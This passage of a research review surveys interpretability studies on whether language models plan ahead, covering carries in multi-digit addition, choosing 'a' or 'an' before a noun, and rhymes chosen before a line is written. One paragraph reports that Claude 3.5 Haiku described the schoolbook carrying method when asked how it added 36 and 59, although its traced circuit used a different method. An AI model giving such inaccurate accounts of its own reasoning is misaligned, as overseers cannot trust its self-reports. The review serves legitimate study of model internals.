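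So the same model follows a chain of carries inside a token but often misses one that starts in the next token. A plausible reason is that ignoring the lower columns within a token would make most answers wrong during training, while looking one column past a token boundary is enough for nine sums in ten. A model therefore has much less to gain from learning to look further across the boundary.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests how a model can work out several digits at once. It identifies groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds largely independently. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from another sum, chosen so that the new units should produce a carry. If that group also handled the carry, the tens digit should have risen by one, for instance from 572 to 582. From the results, they conclude that separate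 mechanisms probably determine the carry. A model built this way could learn to add the digits in each position long before it learned to carry between positions.

### Small models that follow the whole chain

The transformer design does not prevent exact addition from the left. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers from scratch on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Most of the models had two or three layers and about 10 million parameters. The models wrote their answers with the leading digit first, one digit per token. Twenty-nine of the 46 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

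An earlier model by Quirke and Barez had only one layer and reached 99 per cent accuracy. For 555 + 446, which is 1001, it output 0901. The tens digit is right because the model accounted for the carry from 5 + 6. But it treated the tens column, whose digits sum to 9, as producing no carry. A model that looks ahead only one column makes this error if it always assumes that a sum of 9 produces no carry.

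Quirke and colleagues examined the accurate models and found that they give each column one of three labels based on the sum of its digits. A sum of 10 or more gets 1, because the column certainly passes on a carry. A sum of 8 or less gets 0. A sum of 9 gets U, for uncertain, except in the units column, where no carry can arrive and 9 counts as 0. A function called TriAdd then combines the labels of neighbouring columns. It keeps the left label if it is 0 or 1 and uses the right label if the left is U.

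For 555 + 448, the method runs as follows:

1. The units are 5 + 8 = 13, so their label is 1. The tens and the hundreds are both 5 + 4 = 9, so their labels are U.
2. TriAdd combines the hundreds and the tens. Both are U, so the result is still U.
3. TriAdd combines this U with the 1 from the units. The result is 1, which means that the hundreds pass on a carry, and the first digit of the answer is 1.
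4. The carry into the hundreds comes from the tens (U) and the units (1), so it is 1. The hundreds digit is the last digit of 9 + 1, which is 0.
5. The carry into the tens is 1 as well, so the tens digit is also 0. The units digit is the last digit of 13, and the full answer is 1003.

A model doesn't have to pass the carry along one column at a time. The carry out of any column equals the label of the nearest non-U column, which is either that column or one to its right. A model can find this column by comparing positions, which attention does in parallel. This may be why two layers can handle thirteen digits, although Quirke and colleagues have not shown that any particular attention head selects this column.

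To check that the models use this method, Quirke and colleagues searched all 27 accurate models that can add and found the same set of components in each. In four models, they also patched hidden states between sums. Changing only the deciding carry flipped just the answer digit that depends on it, and that digit stayed the same when a patch left the carry unchanged. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with their average activity. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

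The written-out method has determined every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign. The models also label each column as they read it, but they don't combine the labels until they write the answer. Someone who probed for the final carry at the equals sign might find little trace of it and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't going to compute it.

Extra depth and altered training data made this possible. With a single layer, more hard examples sped up training but did not lower the final error. The smallest design that lowered it had two layers with three attention heads each. Long chains are rare in random sums, and early models failed on them, so Quirke and colleagues altered 60 per cent of the training questions to make such cases more common. Language models trained on ordinary text do not get this extra practice.

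Experiments on multiplication also show that training matters. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely under standard training. When the researchers also trained it to predict the running sum at each step, it reached 99 per cent accuracy without writing out any working. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model wrote a space before each digit of a product and used the position of the space to hold the incoming carry. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics that others have found in large language models, because those models' training data never required them to handle carries systematically.

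### Claude 3.5 Haiku and 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, used to add 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel. One estimates the size of the result, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths favour 95.

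This circuit needs no separate step for the carry from 6 + 9 = 15, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. The method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Wrong answers would be off by a multiple of 10, such as 85 or 105. A missed or invented carry in the schoolbook method would produce the same errors, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which method was used.

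Haiku also writes 95 as a single token, so like Llama-3 it doesn't have to output the 9 before it has computed the 5. The circuit is evidence of parallel computation inside one forward pass, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a sum that takes up several tokens. Quirke and colleagues contrast Haiku's mixture of lookup tables and estimates with the exact method of their small models, and don't claim that their findings apply to large ones.

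When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method does give 95, but they found no sign of it in the circuit. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and learned to do addition separately, by being trained to predict the right answers. Its description of carrying the 1 is therefore not evidence that it did so.

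### Writing the units first

If the order of the digits causes the difficulty, reversing it should help. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023). They trained some small models from scratch on sums with the answers in the usual order, and others on the same sums with the answers reversed, so that 402 became 204. The models that wrote the units first needed fewer examples to learn accurate addition.

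In a reversed answer, each digit already written reveals the next carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains the difficult case, a column whose digits sum to 9. An answer digit of 0 there means that the column received a carry and passes it on, while a 9 means that there was no carry in or out. In the reversed answer to 147 + 255, a model that has written 2 and then 0 can use 4 + 5 and the 0 to determine that the hundreds column receives a carry. It never has to go back to the units, however long the chain of carries. The written digits supply the information that the models of Quirke and colleagues compute internally with the labels and TriAdd.

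A model trained to write its answers in reverse, starting with the units, can still learn the leading digit first. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999, using a million examples, and measured its errors on each digit throughout training. It learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. With reversed answers, the model learned the digits in the same order even though it wrote the thousands digit last, and it learned more slowly overall than with ordinary answers.

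Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the simple correlations a model can pick up. If one of the four numbers is in the 900s, the total is likely to be large, so that number's hundreds digit gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer. But no single digit in the question gives any information about the answer's hundreds, tens or units digit. The 9 in 349, for example, doesn't help predict the units digit of the total unless we also know the other three units digits. Once a model can partly predict the carry into the thousands, however, the hundreds digits start to help it predict the hundreds digit of the answer, and so on down to the units.

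They tested this explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the model's error rates on the lower digits were still close to the 90 per cent expected from guessing. Because the random labels might have disrupted training, they also tried keeping the correct answers and removing the reward for predicting the thousands digit. The three lower digits again stayed at chance. Models with 20 million and 100 million parameters also learned from the leading digit down, as did Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. Writing out the sums of the hundreds, tens and units before the answer changed the course of learning but did not make the model learn the digits in order from the units up.

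Lee and colleagues studied the addition of two numbers rather than four, so their results are compatible with this one. With two numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on two digits, which have 100 combinations. With four numbers, it depends on four digits, which have 10,000 combinations, and knowing only some of those digits does not narrow down the answer. Reversing the answer makes carries easier, but it also puts the hardest digit to learn first. With two numbers, that digit is easy enough to learn that reversal still helps.

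The order in which a model learns the digits also doesn't determine how the trained model computes them. Zhao and colleagues measured only outputs, and a fully trained model could still use the units digit it has already written to work out the next carry. Their results do show that putting the digits in a convenient order is not enough to make a model learn the convenient procedure.

### Recent models without written working

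Larger models handle much longer sums, but they still make errors in the same borderline cases. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems to add two random numbers of equal length and write just the answer, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and all but one fell well below 100 per cent accuracy as the numbers grew. The exception, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run code, usually computed the sum with a short program.

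Bie and colleagues sorted the errors by the first wrong digit. Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1 were "close carry" errors. In these, the column to the right of that first wrong digit adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it, and the model either carries from a 9 or fails to carry from a 10. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, in which the model adds one number as if it were shifted by one or more places. Misalignment has more to do with how the model splits numbers into tokens than with lookahead. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

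The close carry errors were largely independent, as if the model had the same small chance p of failing at every borderline column. A sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns, so a failure rate of 1 per cent would make about one sum in six wrong. This independence fits a noisy estimate of the carry better than a rule that stops at a fixed distance.

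The prompt asked for no working in the reply, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they reply, so their results may not show what a model can do in its hidden states alone. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) let the models reason first, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 still fell steadily as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were erratic but became regular when the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without a prescribed procedure, the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

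Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran a stricter test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They switched off reasoning and made each model continue directly from the word "Answer:". In this setup, with ten worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 90.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying two such numbers is harder than adding them because each middle column of the product sums several digit products. The carries can therefore be much larger than 1, and the model has to allow for them before it writes the first digit.

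This result doesn't show which method the model uses, but it rules out a lookahead as crude as the one-column rule for numbers of this size. Performance without written working has also improved outside arithmetic. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates the questions that models answer without a chain of thought by how long people need to answer them. GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The time a person needs for questions that frontier models get right half the time has doubled about once a year since 2019.

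## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the next word. The model only has to work out the noun from the clue and determine whether that noun begins with a vowel sound, whereas addition may require it to follow a carry across many columns. It can also write "a" without working out the noun and usually be right, because "a" is far more common in English than "an".

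*We found an neuron in GPT-2* reports a test of GPT-2 Large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The word "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times, so the model correctly predicted at most one in eight of them.

### Agreement in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen wrote three sets of prompts. Each prompt leads to a particular word, and the function word before it has to agree with that word. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each form of the function word, they measured recall, the share of prompts requiring that form on which the model predicted it.

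| Choice | Example | Prompts | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is → an accountant | 353 for "a", 105 for "an" | "an": zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, above 80% at 14 billion |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there → is 1 | 360 in total | "is": poor up to 4 billion, perfect from 8 billion |
| el / la (Spanish "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es → el pulpo (the octopus) | 223 for "el", 188 for "la" | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 60% |

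A model that always writes "a" gets 77 per cent of the first set right, and the two smallest models do this. Recall of "an" rises steadily through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Recall of "a" is above 80 per cent in all five models. These models had extra training to follow instructions, but the versions without it have slightly higher recall of "an" at 1.7 billion parameters and above, so models evidently learn this skill from ordinary text.

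The small models can subtract, even though they fail at "is". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb themselves, sometimes the wrong one, the small models still wrote the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They may subtract only when the number is due, which is one token too late to choose the verb. Lack of depth does not obviously explain the delay, since a model has the same layers at both positions, although choosing the verb takes a further step after the subtraction.

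The 14-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one, by contrast, often changed the number to fit a wrong verb. After "is", they tended to answer 1 even when more than one animal remained. Better agreement can therefore turn an early mistake in the verb into a wrong answer.

### From the clue to the article

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace how the models choose the article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the clue about financial records activates features for "accountant" at the word "is". These features activate others that raise the probability of "acc", the noun's first token. Those in turn activate features that raise the probability of "an", which the model then writes. The "accountant" features also respond to the word in ordinary text, so they are not specific to planning.

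To test this on all the prompts, Hanna and Ameisen needed a rule for finding the noun features. They counted a feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the probability of the expected noun (or its beginning) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then made two changes and measured the probability of the correct article:

- Where the model had chosen the right article, they set the noun features to zero. This lowered the probability of "an" on prompts that required it.
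- Where the model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the noun features by five. This raised the probability of "an" sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Neither change had much effect on prompts that required "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help, so the improvement does not come from the disturbance itself.

The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. Without the features for "accountant" or "biologist", the model writes "a", which is wrong only before "accountant". Multiplying the features can't improve results much on prompts that call for "a", because the models rarely get these wrong. A correct "a" is therefore very weak evidence that a model has looked ahead, and almost all the evidence for lookahead comes from "an".

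GPT-2 Large has a component that could be the last step of such a circuit. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* tested the model on a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree and then something from an apple tree, and the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. When a lemon tree replaced the apple tree, the model preferred "a". Copying the activation of one layer 31 neuron from the apple run into the lemon run recovered half of the difference between the two articles. The model defaults to "a", and this neuron makes "an" more likely by adding a vector close to the one for the token "an". However, the prompt already contained "apple", which makes the noun easier to find than "accountant".

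The mid-sized Qwen models seem to choose the wrong article because they don't find the noun in time. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer noun features active than when they correctly wrote "an". Amplifying the features that were active often corrected the article, so these models must already have the connection from noun to article. The two smallest models rarely had any noun features active.

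### Does the model choose the article because of the noun?

The noun features' direct effect on the output can explain only part of these results. The "accountant" feature might happen to point in nearly the same direction as the output vector for "an", which would raise the probability of "an" without any step that selects an article to suit the noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again but froze all the other features, which left only the direct effect. Setting the noun features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

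Hanna and Ameisen also amplified the noun features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the noun features don't produce articles by themselves. It also shows a limit of the mechanism, since the features led to the noun without preparing the words before it. The circuit may work only where the context already calls for an article. The main experiment measured the article but not whether the noun followed, so the evidence that these features cause both words comes from two different settings.

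Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a unit, like a long word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing "acc" at the start of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that models use a similar mechanism for "there is 1 dog left", which is an unlikely phrase to store whole. This is a good argument about verbs, but a model could still store common nouns with their articles. A more relevant result is that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, as in "a accountant". This is hard to explain if the model stores the noun only with its article.

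Invented words provide a more direct test, since a model cannot have stored an article with a word it has never seen. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports such a test on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. (Allomorphs are variant forms of the same element, such as "a" and "an".) Kim and Lee first trained a classifier on the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the model, to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an". The training words all had spellings that matched their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". The classifier got 129 of 132 exceptions right across the three models, including "hour" and "university", which shows that it had found a direction that reflects sound rather than spelling.

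Kim and Lee then created 500 invented tokens from random vectors that resembled those of real words. They put each one into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked the models for a translation, and started the English answer with "I saw". The Chinese sentence gave no clue to the article. The models almost always chose "a" when Kim and Lee moved an invented token towards the consonant end of the sound direction, and mostly chose "an" when they moved it towards the vowel end. The models must therefore have learned something general about sound, even if they also store some common phrases whole.

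This fits the failures of the small Qwen models, although those belong to a different generation or family. In the translation task, the noun is in the prompt and the model only has to match an article to it, while in the "accountant" task it also has to work out the noun. A small model can have the rule for choosing an article and still write "a" because it hasn't worked out the noun.

Kim and Lee also studied cases in which the word after the article wasn't in the prompt. They trained a linear map to use the hidden state just before the article to predict the final hidden state at the article, which determines the next word. In late layers, the correct next word was among the map's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. In Llama-3.3-70B it was 82 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at randomly chosen positions. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top prediction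 was right for both the article and the next word, so these figures are for easy cases.

They then used the map to find the sound direction in the hidden state before the article, and changed the state along it. The small models switched articles in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model in 86 per cent. These switches may not show that the predicted sound determines the article, because the effect was largest in the last few layers, where the hidden state also encodes the article the model is about to write. Since words after "an" begin with a vowel sound, the map could have learned to predict a vowel from the article itself. Changing the state along that direction would then change the article directly. The test with invented words does not have this problem, because Kim and Lee changed only the noun.

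Together, these results make it likely that models choose "an" because of the noun they are about to write. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Choosing "an" this way can meet Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, but not the criteria of Nainani and colleagues, which require a change in at least one token between the next token and the planned one, because there are no tokens between "an" and "accountant".

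Nainani and colleagues describe a similar choice by Gemma-2-2B in computer code. The model was writing a command to sort a list by the second item of each entry. After the name of the list, it could either write a comma and specify what to sort by, or close the bracket. When they suppressed features for the "1" that would later identify the second item, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1". The choice of a comma therefore depended on features for a later token. Gemma-2-2B is smaller than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, which still often fail to write "an" when it is needed. However, the earliest of these features was in the lowest layer at the word "sorted", where suppressing it may have done little more than alter the model's representation of that word.

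### Other languages

The Spanish results are much weaker. None of the Qwen models exceeded 60 per cent recall for "la", and deleting or amplifying the noun features hardly changed the article. Hanna and Ameisen found few such features, and some of those responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't help to choose between "el" and "la". They suspect that the models are not good enough at Spanish.

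Kim and Lee's results for French and Italian lend this some support. They repeated the linear map experiment with a model built for each language. Steering along the sound direction switched the article in 75 per cent of French cases and 66 per cent of Italian ones. But the French choice was between "l'" before a vowel and "le" or "la" before a consonant, with "le" and "la" treated as one class, so their experiment tested sound, like the English one, and not gender. None of these experiments shows that a model chooses an article to match the gender of a noun it is about to write.

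Hanna and Ameisen had more success in Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the choice depends on the noun. In ten sentences, they weakened the features for the expected noun and added those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the other noun in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally rising with model size. Direct effects alone produced about half as much change. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so this resemblance may explain more of the result than it does in English.

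### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested whether they could change the article before a noun by changing a model's answer to a question. They chose ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and steered the model from each noun toward the other. They computed each steering vector from 13 questions per noun and added it near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer.

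In all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, steering made the other noun more frequent and shifted the articles to match. For example, steering a question about an eye towards "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common. But when the question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other far less often than a question about that other noun would have. The researchers conclude that the model probably represents the answer at several positions and layers, of which they changed only one.

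Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, where it may only do what rewording the question would. Results at the question mark are more informative because the question mark has no subject matter of its own. Steering worked best there for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, which either noun could answer, such as one about an endangered large mammal.

It is also unclear what the vector changes, because the two nouns in every pair take different articles. The vector could contain a preference for an article as well as a noun. It might make the model write "a" directly, rather than through the choice of noun, and "heart" would then become more likely than "eye" because it fits the article.

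Maar and colleagues addressed this possibility in a smaller experiment on "is" and "are" with Gemma3 27B. The answer to each question was 1 or 3, and the model normally got almost all the verbs and numbers right. Steering at the question mark from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53 per cent of cases, but never changed the number. The vector apparently made the verb plural without changing the answer, which is poor evidence for planning.

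Steering from 3 towards 1 worked less often. On average it produced "is" in 9.4 per cent of cases and the answer 1 in 9.0 per cent. On a question about 7 keys of which 4 were lost, it produced "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered 1. The verb alone therefore can't explain the changed number, so in at least some cases the vector must have altered the model's answer as well as its grammar. The test set had only ten questions for each answer, so a single question like this one could account for most of the average effect on the verb.

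## Whether models choose a rhyme before writing the line

A model has to look only one word ahead to choose "an" before "accountant", but a rhyme can require it to look much further. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first and also make sense after all the words before it.

A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could pick the last word first, say "rabbit", and write a line that leads up to it. Or it could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that rhymes with the first line. Improvisation works better for sounds with many rhymes. A model can usually find a suitable rhyme for "light" at the last moment, but hardly anything rhymes with "grab it" except "rabbit" and "habit". If neither makes sense after the words the model has already written,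 it can't go back and change them.

A model can therefore improvise a couplet and still rhyme, though some lines will be odd, whereas 147 + 255 forces it to look ahead. To find out whether a model improvises or plans, researchers look for an early representation of the rhyme and test its effects. Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition of planning requires this representation to cause the later rhyme (forward planning) and to make the model write words that suit that rhyme (backward planning).

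A hidden state that represents the sound of the rhyme before the second line begins may only record what the model has read, because the first line ends with that sound. The word "rabbit" isn't in the prompt, so a state that represents "rabbit" at that point means the model has already narrowed down how the second line will end.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best evidence that a model can pick the rhyme first comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit". To check, they traced the causes of "rabbit" backwards using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million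 features, each of which can contribute to the output of several layers.

The trace led back to the line break, which the model processes before it writes the second line. Features at the word "it" activate features for the sound of the rhyme, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. At the last token before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features activate others that make the model write the word. Two candidate rhymes were active before the line began, much like the weighted candidates for the number in "Here are five reasons".

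Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the planned words at the line break, or added different ones, and this strongly changed the probabilities for the last word. To test whether position mattered, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token after another. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

These experiments concern the last word, so they are evidence of forward planning. Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of backward planning by tracing the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features activated features that respond just before comparisons, and these made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to a line that suits "habit", which Maar and colleagues quote as "His hunger was a powerful habit".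 This line doesn't need "like", because hunger can literally be a habit but not a rabbit. For this couplet, Haiku meets both conditions of the strict definition.

Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" in one run and the path of "a lone white rabbit" in the other. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme, but the earlier words in each line suit its ending well. The 70 per cent figure measures only the endings. The evidence that Haiku adapts the rest of the line comes from the carrot couplet and from successful samples that the researchers selected.

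"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. The test of interventions at different token positions used a single poem. It also changed the activity of features for whole words, so it doesn't rule out that the model still uses the sound at "grab it" while it writes the second line.

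Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which improvised the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They tested the predictions leading up to the rhyme and found no feature that met their criteria for planning. They then examined about 26,000 features that together explain most of the model's preference for "habit". One group responded to sounds like the end of "grab it", and another to compulsion, as in "had to" and "must". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last token. The wording is consistent with this, since "crunchy" leads the reader to expect a food. This is only one poem, but it shows that a model can rhyme correctly on a difficult sound without planning.

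### Where the rhyme is when the second line begins

A planning site is a position and layer where changing a representation changes a word several tokens later. In a couplet, the two obvious candidates are the line break and the cue word, meaning the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Ma and Rui compared these two positions in 14 openly available models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

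Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that the model would go on to write. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. They point out that this may be a side effect of attention. If the line break attends strongly to the cue word, its hidden state will contain the rhyme whether or not the model later uses it from there.

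To test whether the models use this information, the researchers took five pairs of first lines that differ only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched hidden states from one line into the other at a single position and counted how often the ending rhymed with the cue word from the source line. The table gives the percentage of endings that did so when they patched every layer at that position.

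| Model | Cue word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

The line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, replacing the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time. As with the bracket-matching models, a probe could read information that the model didn't use.

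Replacing one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B shows that the position where a change affects the rhyme shifts from the cue word to the line break. In the lower layers, a change at the cue word alters the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stops working and changes at the line break begin to work, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of lines, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

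Attention carries the rhyme from one position to the other. Each layer's attention stage has several heads that work separately. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the cue word. Replacing the output of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. In a stricter version, changing only the information these five heads took from the cue word produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

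Gemma-3-27B therefore copies information about the rhyme to the line break and uses it from there. But the five heads copy from the cue word, so they may pass on only its sound, and the model may not have chosen a rhyming word yet. Ma and Rui also measured only how the second line ended, and their prompts for this experiment supplied its first few words, such as "and hoped that". The result supports forward planning of a sound, but the experiment did not test backward planning.

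Maar and colleagues found much the same pattern by steering. Steering at the cue word could change the rhyme in every model they tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when they prevented later tokens from attending to one of these positions, but rhymed badly when they blocked both. This model can therefore get the rhyme from either position.

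*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that the line break, where Haiku plans its rhyme, has no effect on the rhyme in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The first version of the study had reported a replication of the Haiku result. It gave the models four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" raised that word's probability in Gemma from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent, but only when the feature was added at the final token of the prompt. In July 2026, Jacopin corrected the claim with further experiments on the line break and noted that the final token comes immediately before the rhyme, where an improvising model would also choose its word.

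A single effective position, with no effect elsewhere, turned out to be a common result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up study, added randomly chosen features instead. In ten trials on Gemma 2 2B, every random feature promoted its word most strongly when added at the final token, as did nine out of ten in Llama. Any feature that promotes a word tends to work best right before the model writes a word. Haiku's result is more informative because the effective position was a whole line earlier.

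The follow-up also tested small models with a whole line left to write. Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break before the last line, added the feature there, and collected 8,640 lines under different conditions. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, while the rhyme did not change. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the added word and ends with the poem's original rhyme. The intervention was strong, but it directly affected only one word.

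These features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin had selected them for the words they promote. In Qwen3-0.6B, swapping one added feature for another changed the increase in a word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. This sensitivity also calls for some caution about Haiku's position test, which relied on one "green" feature and for which Lindsey and colleagues give no steering strength.

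Jacopin therefore repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B without using features, replacing the line break's entire state at every layer with the state from a poem that differed only in the cue word. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the line break doesn't determine the rhyme in this model, but it doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still attend to the original cue word.

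### What a change at the cue word shows

Most of the evidence for planning in open models comes from changes at the cue word. Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing". They computed steering vectors from 85 first lines per family, applied them to 20 new lines, and sampled 50 second lines for each. When they steered towards a new family at the cue word, most models rhymed with it about as often as they normally rhymed with the original. Only the models weakest at rhyming did substantially worse.

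The steering can succeed even if the model doesn't plan its rhyme. If steering makes the state at "wing" resemble the state at "night", a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line will attend to that earlier state, use the sound of "night" encoded there, and rhyme with it.

Ma and Rui's examples support this reading. They print five successful changes at the cue word, four of them in the first three layers. In one, they replaced "dark" with "night" in the first layer, which is close to editing the prompt, and the model ended its line with "light". In another example, they changed the cue word to "joy", and the model continued the line about laughing children with "until they all became a toy", which rhymes but makes little sense.

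Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in Qwen-3 models that does this kind of lookup. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels were enough. For couplets that did rhyme, they used transcoders to trace the last word. In the larger models, the process usually ran as follows:

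1. The model begins the second line with little reference to the rhyme.
2. A few tokens before the end, features that respond near the end of a line of verse become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending.
4. Features for the sound at that position, such as "-ayed" from "stayed", activate similar features in the second line. They remain active until the model writes a word like "laid".

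Interventions confirmed the main steps. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features from step 2 early in the line, most models produced a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. Some lines contained several rhymes, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets that all of them had previously rhymed. The lines remained fluent, so the suppression had not damaged the models' ability to write.

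Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for another sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, and it fits their first condition if a sound counts as a concept, since a representation at one token causes a rhyme many tokens later. But the circuit they found suggests that the sound stays represented at the end of the first line until the model retrieves it near the end of the second. That is a much weaker kind of planning than Haiku's, where features for a specific unwritten word were active before the line began.

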